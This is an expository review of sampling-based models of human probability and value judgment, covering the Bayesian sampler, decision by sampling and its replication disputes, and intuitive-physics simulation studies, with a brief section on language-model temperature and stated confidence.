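# Sampling-based models of human judgment and what they imply for language models' probability estimates

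## What does it mean to judge by sampling?

Sampling-based models are cognitive science theories of how people judge probability and value. They propose that a person recalls or imagines a few relevant cases and bases the judgment on them, rather than looking up or calculating a probability. Suppose someone wonders whether it will rain today. She remembers five days that began with the same low cloud and wind, and it rained on two of them, so she estimates a 40% chance of rain. Each remembered day is a mental sample, a term that also covers imagined outcomes.

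The method is quick but coarse. A sample of five days allows only six answers: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If the true chance is 30% or 5%, she cannot give the exact figure, however good her memory is.

Luck adds a further error. Say that it rains on 30% of all mornings like this one, and that her five come to mind at random. Statisticians have a standard formula for how far the count will stray. For a proportion p estimated from n independent cases, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the miss) is

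√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, this comes to 0.205, or about 20 percentage points. About one time in six, her five days would include no rain, and she would put the chance at zero. About as often, she would put it at 60% or higher.

More cases reduce the error, but slowly, because n is under a square root. Halving the error takes four times as many days. San José State University's *Inference for a Proportion* works through a poll of 100 voters in which 55% favor one candidate. The standard error is about 5 points, and the usual margin of two standard errors runs from 45% to 65%, so even 100 voters are too few to tell who is ahead. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) recounts that Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, wanted much more certainty. He estimated that he would need more than 25,000 cases to come within two percentage points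 of the truth at odds of at least a thousand to one. His method was cautious, and the modern formula reduces the figure to about 7,000, which is still more cloudy mornings than anyone remembers.

The formula accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the five days are a random sample of all the days like today, but the days a person remembers may not be one, since a soaking at a wedding is easier to recall than a damp Tuesday. *Are All Data Created Equal?*, a study of how people make intuitive statistical judgments, describes the strategy as "lazy" in the computer science sense, meaning that the person stores observations and computes nothing until a question comes up. This makes the strategy flexible, but it works only if enough of the stored observations are still accessible and undistorted when the person needs them.

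Small samples can also produce extreme estimates. A single remembered day can only give 0% or 100%. Someone who has played the lottery every week and always lost would have to conclude from the count alone that winning is impossible, but players don't conclude this. Zhu and colleagues use this example to argue that people adjust the count using prior expectations, which is the idea behind their model, the Bayesian sampler.

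### Why not calculate?

A person with a full table of probabilities in her head would not need to sample, but that table would be too large. The philosopher Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, gives the example of guessing what a room in someone's home contains. With only five possible items (a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove), there are already 32 possible rooms, and 80 questions like "how likely is a chair, given a window and a lamp?" With forty items, there are over a trillion possible rooms. Another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, called this a "combinatorial explosion" and concluded that the probabilities behind everyday judgments have to be implicit.

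Storage is only part of the problem. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Z

The numerator is easy enough to compute. It is how strongly H predicts the evidence, multiplied by how plausible H was beforehand. But Z is the sum of that product over every possible hypothesis, and *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) explains that this sum can be intractable. For the rain question, it would include every state the atmosphere might be in this morning.

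Sampling avoids having to compute Z. Comparing two hypotheses takes only the ratio of their probabilities, and Z cancels because it is the same for both. Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms use this fact. They start at one hypothesis, consider another (often a close neighbor), move there or stay put depending on the ratio, and repeat. Over a long run they visit each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, so we can estimate the probabilities by counting visits instead of computing the sum. But each sample tends to resemble the one before it, so ten such samples carry less information than ten independent ones.

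A second attraction of sampling is that its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of possibilities. The standard error formula contains only p and n, so for the same p, five independent samples give as accurate an estimate for a trillion possible rooms as for 32. But independent samples are hard to get. Icard points out that drawing perfect samples is in general as hard as doing the exact calculation, so a brain that samples would presumably have to use imperfect ones.

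The samples can come from memory or from simulation. Zhu and colleagues illustrate both with the coconut shy, a game at English village fairs in which players throw a ball to knock a coconut off a stick. Someone wondering about her chances can recall earlier throws, her own and other people's. She can also imagine the throw several times, with the ball following a slightly different path each time. Each imagined throw counts as one success or one failure, just as a remembered throw does. For an event with no close precedent, she may have to rely on simulation alone.

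### From a method to a theory of the mind

*Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* (Chater, Zhu, Spicer and colleagues, 2020) hypothesizes that the brain approximates probability calculations by drawing samples from memory or mental simulation, without representing probabilities or calculating with them. The hypothesis is meant to settle a long-standing conflict between two branches of cognitive science. One treats the mind as a Bayesian inference machine and has had success with perception, language and the control of movement. The other has spent half a century documenting how badly people reason about probability. Both could be right if the brain samples, because the samples would come from a good internal model of the world and many of the errors would come from drawing so few of them.

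If a person never has the number in her head, it is unclear what her probability is. Earlier theorists such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied her probability of rain to the bets she would accept. Icard instead identifies her subjective probability with the propensity of her internal model to generate samples in which it rains. If it would rain in 30 out of 100 samples, her probability is 30%, even if she answers 40% today and 20% tomorrow.

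Icard's room example shows how a mechanism can have such propensities without storing them. It uses a small network with five switches, one for each item, and ten weights, one for each pair of items, which record how strongly the two go together or exclude each other. Each switch turns on or off at random, with odds that depend on the weights and the other switches. When the network runs with "window" and "lamp" held on, a chair turns up 81% of the time, compared with 24% when "stove" and "sink" are held on. The network stores neither percentage. Its ten weights take the place of a table with 80 entries, and finding an entry means running the network and counting how often the item turns up.

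Chater and colleagues deny that the brain represents probabilities, while Icard holds that it represents them implicitly. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "represent", since neither side thinks the brain stores a list of probabilities and looks them up.

Icard applies the idea only to some judgments. Someone asked to guess the next roll of a die with five red faces and one green will say red, but if she were answering from a single mental sample, she would say green one time in six. A layperson's confidence in a mathematical conjecture is another exception, because it rests on what experts think rather than on imagining cases in which the conjecture holds. Icard guesses that sampling applies to moderately difficult problems in areas where a person has a rich intuitive model, but says this is still too vague.

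### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

Testing any of this requires a way to grade probability judgments, and there are two different standards. The first is coherence, which means that a set of estimates follows the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain a 40% chance and a dry day 70% is incoherent, because the two have to add up to 100%. So is someone who thinks rain with wind is more likely than rain. We can check coherence without knowing anything about the weather. The second standard is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so checking it requires a record of when it rained. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain.

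A forecaster's estimates can be coherent but badly calibrated. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day every morning, the estimates are coherent because they add up to 100%. But if it rains on only three days in ten, the forecaster's 90% predictions come true only 30% of the time.

Real forecasters have made milder versions of this mistake. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau examined 85 rain forecasts and reported that when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained half the time. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability". The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes the usual way to display it. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, then plots how often the event happened in each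 bin against the stated probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate that the stated probabilities were too high. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a dry day after a single 70% forecast of rain shows very little.

Calibration alone is a low bar, though. A forecaster who says 30% every day in that same town is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in the same paper, also rewards telling the days apart. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, it is the average of

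(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and the range is 0 to 1. Brier's original formula also added the squared error on "no rain", which doubles every figure and gives a range of 0 to 2, so scores from older work need halving before comparison. Over ten days in the imaginary town, three of them wet, the modern score works out as follows.

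| Stated chance of rain | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every day | No | 0.57 |
| 0% every day | No | 0.30 |
| 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| 80% on the wet days, 10% on the dry days | No, too timid | 0.019 |

The last forecaster is imperfectly calibrated but still scores far better than the others, because she can tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and the second row shows why. With a 30% chance of rain and no way to tell the days apart, a forecast of 30% gets the best average score, and rounding it down to zero makes the score worse.

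The score also penalizes sampling error. If the chance of rain is p and a person reports the fraction of n independent samples in which it rains, her average score is p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n. The first term is the average score of someone who knew p, and the second is the squared standard error of the reported fraction. At p = 0.3, her average score is 0.42 with one sample and 0.252 with five, compared with 0.21 for someone who knew p.

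### Language models

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it might add next (the token probability), the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the candidates are "rain" at 60%, "snow" at 30% and "sun" at 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and close to zero the software picks "rain" practically every time. Many recent models generate a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the problem, before the final answer. If a user asks about the weather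 and the model answers "there is a 70% chance of rain", that 70% is the model's stated confidence. This differs from the token probability of "70", which is the chance that the model writes that number at that point in the text.

People and language models both give varying answers to the same question, so a single answer from either may be one draw from something that holds more information. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise in Cognition* that people's judgments of an event's probability shift from one occasion to the next even when they have learned nothing new in between. A language model running at a temperature above zero can likewise write 60% on one run and 75% on the next.

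## How can a few remembered values decide what something is worth?

Sampling can produce judgments of value as well as of probability. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006 that people have no internal scale for converting pounds into satisfaction. In their theory, decision by sampling, the subjective value of an amount is its rank among a few amounts the person has in mind.

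Stewart (2009), in *Decision by Sampling*, describes the procedure. The person first gathers a handful of comparison values, some from the choice in front of her and some from memory. She compares the amount with each of them, noting only which is larger, and counts how often the amount wins:

value of x = (number of comparison values smaller than x) / (number of comparison values)

The theory uses such crude comparisons because people are good at telling which of two lines is longer or which of two tones is louder, but bad at estimating a line's length or a tone's loudness as a number.

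Suppose a shopper has five amounts in mind: £2, £3, £5, £8 and £20. An offer of £4 is higher than two of the five, so its value is 0.4. An offer of £6 is higher than three (0.6), and an offer of £16 is higher than four (0.8). Going from £4 to £6 adds 0.2 to the value, and going from £6 to £16 also adds 0.2, although that step is five times as large. Similarly, going from £1 to £11 raises the value from 0 to 0.8, while going from £11 to £21 adds only 0.2. An extra pound is most likely to lift an offer above another remembered amount when the offer is below £10, because four of the five amounts are in that range.

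With only five comparison values, the curve rises in steps, and £9 and £19 get the same value. On another day she would remember other amounts, and the steps would be in different places. If the amounts come to mind at random, the average of her valuations over many days is the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of all amounts in her environment that are smaller than x. On any one day, her valuation differs from F(x) by sampling error, because she remembers only a few amounts.

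### From bank records to a value curve

The formula can predict how people value money from the amounts they come across. The benchmark is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In prospect theory, each extra pound matters less than the one before, losses weigh more than equal gains, and people respond too strongly to changes in probability near 0 and 100%. Kahneman and Tversky shaped their curves to fit people's choices, while Stewart, Chater and Brown tried to derive the same shapes from records of everyday life.

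For gains, they used about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a large UK bank. Small payments far outnumbered large ones, so F rises steeply at first and then flattens, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. Stewart fitted a power function, in which value is proportional to the amount raised to some exponent, and got an exponent of 0.47. With that exponent, doubling a sum raises its value by about 39%. Estimates from earlier experiments, some of which asked people how much money would make them twice as happy, ranged from 0.43 to 0.54.

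That agreement depends on the range of payments the curve covers. Over the full range, the exponent drops to 0.11, because nearly every amount above roughly £10,000 is larger than almost all the payments in the records. Stewart responds that someone judging a salary or a house price recalls other large sums, not the price of a cup of coffee. This is plausible, but it means that the bank records alone no longer determine the curve, and the theory must also explain which values come to mind.

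The curve for losses came from payments out of the accounts. Stewart and Mullett report in *Process Tracing, Sampling, and Drift Rate Construction* that the whole sample, including payments in and out, contained 1.8 million transactions. Small debits were even more common than small credits, so a £10 loss ranks higher among remembered losses than a £10 gain does among remembered gains. The loss therefore seems larger than the gain.

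Stewart, Chater and Brown counted probability phrases such as "a fair chance" in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and placed each phrase at the percentage people take it to mean. Phrases near 0 and 100%, such as "impossible" and "always", were much more frequent than those in the middle, so the resulting curve is steep at the ends and flat in between. This would explain a well-known puzzle in Kahneman and Tversky's results. Given an 80% chance of £4,000 or a sure £3,000, 80% of participants took the sure money. When the chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The step from 80% to 100% passes many more common phrases than the step from 20% to 25%.

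The argument for delays is similar. According to Exploring Economics' *decisions by sampling*, people deal with short waits more often than long ones, so the gap between tomorrow and next week seems much bigger than the same gap a year from now. A reward therefore loses value quickly over the first days of waiting and slowly after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting.

Nobody has a record of the amounts, phrases and delays that a person recalls, so all four derivations use stand-ins for memory. They show that ordinary experience could produce the familiar curves.

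### Why ranks?

Rahul Bhui and Samuel Gershman argued in 2018 that ranking makes good use of a limited nervous system. Amounts of money have no upper limit, but neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the brain must represent all amounts with a limited set of signals. Suppose it has four signal levels for amounts up to £1,000, and that 97% of the amounts a person meets are under £250, with 1% in each of the other three quarters of the scale. If each level covers £250, nearly every amount produces the same signal, which then carries about 0.24 bits of information. If each level instead covers a quarter of the amounts the person meets, the signal carries 2 bits, the most that four levels can. The curve that spreads amounts evenly over the levels is F, the same curve that counting wins produces on average.

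This derivation assumes a noiseless signal, but a small sample is noisy. Bhui and Gershman showed that an efficient code for a noisy signal must smooth the ranks, so that each comparison counts partially, by an amount that depends on how far apart the two values are. Both an amount's rank and its position between the lowest and highest values then matter.

Psychologists already had a theory of that kind. In Parducci's range-frequency theory of 1965, a judgment is a weighted average of the two:

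value of x = w × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × rank of x

For the shopper's £6, the position in the range is 4/18, or 0.22, and the rank is 0.6. Weighting the two equally gives a value of 0.41. Decision by sampling uses only the rank, a choice Brown and Walasek (2023) defend in *Homo Ordinalus and Sampling Models*. Stewart suggests that values from long-term memory can partly replace the range term, because they stay the same when the current options change. But he also reports a study of British employees by Brown and colleagues in which both terms mattered. At a given salary, people were more satisfied if their pay ranked higher in their company and if it was nearer the top of the company's pay range.

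Brain recordings give some support to the idea that people value a reward by its rank among other rewards. Stewart and Mullett describe an experiment by Mullett and Tunney that used very unevenly spaced rewards. The difference in brain activity between 10p and 30p was the same as between £5 and £10, although the second gap is 25 times as wide. This would not happen if the brain simply rescaled its response to the range of rewards on offer.

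### From values to choices

A gamble has amounts and probabilities, so the theory needs a way to combine them. In a version by Stewart and Simpson (2008), the person picks one attribute of one gamble at random, compares it with a value from the choice or from memory, and gives that gamble a point if it wins. She repeats this until one gamble is far enough ahead. In a variant, the first gamble to reach T points wins. If each point goes to gamble A with probability p, the chance that she chooses A is

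Σ (T + i − 1)! / (i! (T − 1)!) × pᵀ × (1 − p)ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to T − 1

*Erratum for Stewart (2009)* (Stewart, 2020) gives this corrected formula. With p = 0.6, she chooses A 68% of the time if three points are enough to decide, and 81% of the time if it takes ten. The same small advantage can therefore produce hesitant or confident choices, depending on how long she keeps comparing.

With no parameters fitted to the data, the model predicted the majority's preference in all 16 of Kahneman and Tversky's choices that Stewart and Simpson tested, even though it adds points for probabilities and amounts where standard theories multiply the two. Stewart explains that the model's predictions approximate those of the multiplying theories. Those theories already fit these choices, so the model's success is weak evidence that people count wins.

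Choices among three options are harder to explain because people break a rule that holds in any theory where each option has a fixed value, which is that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. Noguchi and Stewart (2018) give an example with cars in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*. Car A has better fuel economy, car B is cheaper, and buyers are evenly split. The dealer then adds car D, which is slightly worse than A on both counts but still has better fuel economy than B. Almost nobody wants D, but more buyers now choose A.

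Counting wins explains this "attraction effect". Without D, A and B each win one of their two comparisons. Adding D gives A three wins out of four, because A beats D on both attributes and B on fuel economy. B wins two of its four, both on price.

Simple counting doesn't explain why people also favor a compromise. If the third car is even more economical and more expensive than A, each car wins two of its four comparisons, yet A gains buyers. Noguchi and Stewart therefore add a rule about attention, based on eye-tracking. People look back and forth between two options on one attribute at a time, most often when the options are similar. In the model, the chance of evaluating a value is proportional to the sum of exp(−3D) over the other values in mind, where D is the difference between the two values as a fraction of the comparison value. Car A, the compromise, is closest to the others, so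 its values are evaluated most often and it collects the most points.

A second change to the model accounts for the effect of near-duplicates. When the dealer adds a close copy of B, B loses more buyers than A does. In the model, a 10% advantage wins a comparison only half the time, while a 20% advantage wins more than 99% of the time. B and its copy differ too little to win many comparisons against each other, so both fall behind A.

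With one fixed set of parameters, the model reproduces all three effects, and it fits Noguchi and Stewart's data about as well as two leading rival models. It also predicts that the effects shrink as more values come from long-term memory, consistent with findings that the attraction and compromise effects are weaker for familiar products. But the size of a difference now affects both attention and the chance of winning a comparison, so the model no longer relies purely on whether one value is larger or smaller than another.

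### Changing what people have just seen

If value is rank, changing the comparison values should change what people want. Stewart describes an experiment by Windschitl and Wells in which people judged their chances in a lottery while holding 21 tickets. They felt more likely to win when the other players held 15, 14, 13, 13 and 12 tickets than when they held 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5. The other players held 67 tickets in total in both cases, so the true chance was always 24%. But 21 is larger than all five numbers in the first list and only four in the second.

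In an unpublished experiment by Brown and Saktreger, which Stewart and Mullett report, people named prices for bags of sweets of different weights. The lightest and heaviest bags were the same for everyone, but the weights in between bunched in the middle in one condition and clustered towards the two ends in the other. People priced the same 100g and 150g bags differently in the two conditions. Prices rose fastest where the weights were most crowded, as we would expect if people valued each bag by its rank among the others.

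Ungemach, Stewart and Reimers tested the idea at a campus supermarket in 2011. They offered customers leaving the store a choice between a 55% chance of 50p and a 15% chance of £1.50. Customers were more likely to choose the £1.50 gamble when more of the prices on their receipts fell between 50p and £1.50. Each price in that range puts the two prizes further apart in rank. Customers' total spending made no difference to their choice.

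Stewart and Reimers reversed which of two gambles most people preferred by changing the values they saw first. Participants chose between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75, with each point worth about a penny. Some had first seen probabilities spread from 10% to 60% and amounts bunched between 75 and 100 points. Among the values they had seen, the two probabilities were adjacent in rank, while the two amounts were the lowest and highest, and most chose the 30% chance of 100 points. Most of those who had instead seen bunched probabilities and widely spread amounts chose the 40% chance of 75.

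Stewart, Reimers and Harris reported the most far-reaching result in 2015. In one experiment, one group chose between gambles with prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, while another group's prizes ran from £0 to £500 in £100 steps. In the first set £200 beats four of the other five prizes, and in the second only two. When the researchers fitted a standard economic model to the choices, the first group's value curve bent more sharply. Other prize sets produced curves that bent the opposite way. It seemed that experimenters could give people almost any attitude to risk by choosing which gambles to offer.

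### Do the effects survive closer tests?

Economists and psychologists, including Stewart, then worked together to check that result. Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, call their project a "quasi-adversarial collaboration" because its members had different stakes in the theory and did not plan all the experiments together. They combined 14 new experiments with the five originals, for a total of 1,880 participants. The bending of the curves replicated well. On a scale where the top prize is worth 1, people who saw mostly small prizes valued a mid-sized prize 0.19 higher on average.

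But the effect also appeared where the theory predicts no effect. In four of the new experiments, each participant saw gambles from both sets mixed together, with nothing to show which set a gamble came from. Each participant therefore had only one background of recent values, so splitting their choices by set afterwards should have shown no difference, but it showed a difference of 0.13.

Alempaki and colleagues also compared choices directly, without fitting a curve, using pairs of gambles that appeared in both conditions, such as an 80% chance of £100 against a 20% chance of £500. In the set with many small prizes, £100 ranks higher, so people should choose the safer gamble more often. They chose it slightly less often, with odds 0.90 times those in the other condition (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.97). Simulations suggested that the original effect may have come from how the curves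 were fitted. The simulated choosers had one fixed value curve but made bigger mistakes when the prizes were further apart. Fitting the standard model, which ignores this, produced different curves for the two sets of prizes even though the choosers' preferences were the same.

A similar dispute arose over losses. In 2015, Walasek and Stewart asked people to accept or reject 50/50 gambles, such as winning £10 or losing £10, and varied the ranges of gains and losses. If gains run evenly up to £40 and losses up to £20, a £10 gain is larger than a quarter of the gains and a £10 loss is larger than half of the losses, so people should reject the gamble. If the ranges are swapped, they should accept it. Walasek and Stewart estimated λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and reported that loss aversion could disappear or even reverse.

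André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that λ had been estimated from different gambles in each condition. When they analyzed only the gambles that all conditions shared, the pattern disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, conceded that comparing λ across different gambles had been a mistake. They added that λ is too unstable to be useful, because a person who ranks among the most loss-averse on one random half of her choices may rank among the least on the other half.

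They still defended the context effect. People accepted the same gambles at different rates depending on the ranges they had seen, in the direction decision by sampling predicts. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart acknowledge that this may reflect a general reluctance to gamble rather than a heavier weight on losses. They report that André and de Langhe noted in private correspondence that rejections rose with the stakes at the same rate in every condition, which favors general reluctance. André and de Langhe (2021) replied publicly that a test should look for data that only the theory in question predicts. The acceptance rates don't meet that standard, because the amounts were evenly spaced. Widening their range lowers both the rank of £10 and its position in the range, so a theory based on range alone would predict the same shift.

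In *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin tried to separate the effects of rank and range. They point out that many earlier experiments, including one version of the supermarket study, had changed both together. Walasek and Stewart's follow-up, *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, varied the skew of the amounts as well as the range, but it still tested different groups largely on different gambles. Forsgren and colleagues kept the range almost constant and gave 728 online workers 60 practice choices with mostly low or mostly high amounts. Everyone then faced the same six test choices. Decision by sampling predicts that people who practiced on low amounts would take more risks, because the bigger prize would stand out more to them. They chose the riskier option 45.2% of the time, and those who practiced on high amounts chose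 it 44.2% of the time. The researchers calculated that the data were about 12 times as likely if practice had no effect as if it had one.

How the choices were described did matter. Workers new to the platform took the riskier option about 62% of the time when it was described as a job that might not pay, and about 29% of the time when it was described as a gamble. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people might draw comparison values from long-term memory, with the description determining which memories come up. They also offer explanations that involve no sampling. Practice may also have had an effect that lasted only until the first test choice, but they could not check this because they had not recorded the order of the test choices. Such a brief effect would rarely matter in everyday life.

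This result counts against the claim that recently seen amounts change choices between two gambles. It doesn't contradict the derivation from bank records, which depends on amounts people have encountered over many years, though no experiment has manipulated a lifetime of payments. The ticket and sweets experiments are also unaffected, since they asked for judgments and prices. The evidence for ranking is stronger in those tasks than in choices between gambles.

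## How do people predict by simulating a few possible courses of events?

A person can't predict from memory alone how the first meeting between two of her friends will go. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people answer such questions by starting from the situation as they understand it and imagining how events would unfold. They judge an outcome probable if the imagined events lead to it easily.

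Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the idea with two travelers, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who shared a car to the airport, got stuck in traffic and arrived half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight had left on time, while Tees's had been delayed and had left only five minutes before he arrived. Both men had expected to miss their flights, yet 96% of students thought Tees would be more upset. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this is because saving five minutes is easier to imagine than saving thirty.

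Kahneman and Tversky compared the process to Monte Carlo methods, in which a statistician runs a model many times with random inputs and records how often each outcome occurs. But they expected people to make errors because they judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it, rather than by counting. People would overrate an outcome that follows from one plausible story compared with one that could come about in many individually unlikely ways. For example, a plan with ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going well, has only about a 60% chance of working, but each step is easy to imagine going right. Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a hypothesis and noted that research was lacking.

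### A noisy model of the world

Later researchers developed the idea into a quantitative theory called trajectory simulation. In this theory, a person runs an internal model of the world forward one or more times, with some random noise, and bases a prediction on the outcomes. Most tests involve simple physics, because researchers can build their own simulator and compare its predictions with people's.

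In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* (2013), Kevin Smith and Edward Vul modeled how people predict the path of a bouncing ball by simulating it. Students watched a ball cross part of a computer screen until a gray rectangle hid it, then moved a paddle to where they expected the ball to arrive after up to two bounces off the walls. Their model follows the ordinary laws of motion but adds two kinds of noise. Perceptual noise represents a person's small errors in judging the ball's position and direction, so each simulated run starts slightly off. Motion noise slightly changes the ball's direction at every moment and again at each bounce, as if the table were rough.

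The model predicted the students' guesses almost as well with motion noise alone as with both motion and perceptual noise. It did much worse with perceptual noise alone, because it could not account for how bounces changed the guesses. Smith and Vul caution that motion noise can have the same effect as an error in perceiving the initial direction, so the result doesn't show that people see the direction perfectly.

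The guesses were also too close to the middle of the screen. On the shortest trials without bounces, they had shifted 24% of the way from the ball's true endpoint to the middle, and on the longest trials with two bounces, 84%. Noise alone would not produce this, because the average of many noisy runs ends up close to the true endpoint. Smith and Vul therefore assumed that people combine their simulations with a prior expectation that the ball will end near the middle:

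guess = (s/σₛ² + c/σ_c²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σ_c²)

Here, s is the average endpoint of the simulated runs, c is the middle of the screen, and σₛ and σ_c are the standard deviations of the runs and of the prior expectation. Suppose the runs end 300 pixels above the middle on average and σ_c is 200 pixels. The guess is then 240 pixels above the middle if σₛ is 100 pixels, and 150 if σₛ is 200. The Bayesian sampler pulls probability estimates towards one half in much the same way.

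*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) studied more complicated scenes. Thirteen people saw 60 towers of ten blocks each and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. The paper's model shifts the blocks at random, typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side, and adds a push about as strong as a light tap. It then runs a physics program like those in video games and averages the share of blocks that fall across many runs. Its answers correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for a version without noise, which always gives the true outcome.

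The noise also explains why people misjudged one delicately balanced tower. It stayed up, but people rated it among the least stable. In almost all the noisy runs it fell, because nearly any small shift brings it down. The same simulator predicted which way towers would fall, and how people's answers changed when some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. Formulas based on visible features, such as the heights and positions of the blocks, did worse in every experiment.

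Battaglia and colleagues also estimated how many simulations people run for each judgment. The model's answers vary less when it averages over more simulations, so the researchers looked for the number at which its answers varied as much as people's, and got roughly three to seven. This assumes that all the variation in people's answers comes from the simulations. If people also use the rating scale inconsistently, they must be averaging over more simulations than that.

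### When to stop simulating

In *Think again?*, Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) asked whether people run more simulations when the outcome is harder to predict. Their 320 online participants watched a ball move for about three quarters of a second before a gray box covered it. They pressed one of two keys to predict whether the ball would go through a hole in the wall. They then saw the rest of the ball's path, which included zero, one or two bounces.

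The researchers varied the difficulty by making the hole 100 or 200 pixels wide and by having the ball go through the middle, just get in, just miss or miss by a wide margin. They made all eight combinations for each of 48 opening animations, but showed each participant only one of the eight, so nobody could answer by remembering an earlier trial.

The proposed stopping rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. The person runs one simulation at a time, counts hits and misses, and answers when one count exceeds the other by a set number. Stewart and Simpson's model of choices between gambles uses the same kind of rule.

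For a lead of two, the arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that a single simulation gives the right outcome, and let q = 1 − p. Now take the simulations in pairs. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability q², and in either case the person stops. If they disagree, the score is level and she starts again. Each pair therefore ends the process with probability p² + q², so on average she needs 1/(p² + q²) pairs:

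average number of simulations = 2 / (p² + q²)

chance of a right answer = p² / (p² + q²)

If each simulation has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, she needs 2.44 simulations on average and is right 98.8% of the time. If the chance is 60%, she needs 3.85 on average and is right 69.2% of the time.

| Chance that one simulation is right | Average number of simulations | Right answers with a lead of two |
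|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 60% | 3.85 | 69.2% |
| 75% | 3.20 | 90.0% |
| 90% | 2.44 | 98.8% |

The rule uses more simulations when the outcome is less certain. Someone who always ran three simulations and went with the majority would be right 97.2% of the time in the 90% case and 64.8% in the 60% case, which is worse in both cases than someone following the rule. If people follow the rule, they should also take longer when the outcome is close to a toss-up, which a fixed number of simulations would not predict.

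Participants gave the right answer 72.4% of the time and took about a second on average. They were slowest on trials where their answers split evenly and faster when nearly everyone agreed. Hole size affected response times only when the ball went through the middle of the hole. This is roughly what the rule implies, since a ball heading for the edge has a nearly even chance of going through, whatever the hole's width.

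Bounces slowed people down more than the rule could explain. Response times averaged 0.80 seconds with no bounces, 1.03 with one and 1.25 with two, and each bounce added about 0.15 seconds beyond what the split in answers accounted for. Hamrick and colleagues therefore allowed simulations with more bounces to take longer:

response time = b₀ + (b₁ + b₂ × bounces) × number of simulations

The best fit had a lead of two, with 684 milliseconds for setting up and responding (b₀), 46 for each simulation (b₁) and 64 for each bounce within a simulation (b₂).

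This model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of people who said "in" and 0.67 with response times. Those figures alone don't favor the stopping rule, because a rival model in which everyone runs exactly one simulation did slightly better on the answers (0.80) and about as well on response times (0.66). Bounces make a single simulation slower too, so response times distinguish the two models only when we compare trials with the same number of bounces. In that comparison, the one-simulation model could not predict response times at all. The lead-of-two model's correlation was 0.45 for trials without bounces, but less than 0.2 for trials with one or two.

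So there is some evidence that people vary the number of simulations, but it is fairly weak. One reason may be that the rule predicts only small differences in response time. The average number of simulations can only range from two to four, so at 46 milliseconds each, the hardest trials without bounces should take less than a tenth of a second longer than the easiest. The figure of 46 milliseconds is also hard to take literally, because the replay of the hidden path lasted 1.5 seconds and people would have to imagine it about 30 times as fast as it happened.

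### One imagined outcome or several?

A model that matches a group's answers may still be wrong about every individual in it. Suppose 100 people each imagine the ball's path once, and 70 imagine it going in. A model that runs hundreds of simulations and produces an estimate of 70% will fit the group perfectly, although each person considered only one outcome. In *Physical predictions over time*, Smith, Dechter and colleagues simulated 500 paths for every tenth of a second of a ball game, but suspected that each player used far fewer.

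To find out what each person imagines, researchers need a response that depends on how spread out the imagined outcomes are. In *Prospective uncertainty*, Smith and Vul (2015) let 43 students choose the paddle's length as well as its position. A shorter paddle earned more points if it caught the ball, so it was the better choice when the ball's path seemed certain. Someone who imagines several paths can see how far apart they end, which a single path would not show.

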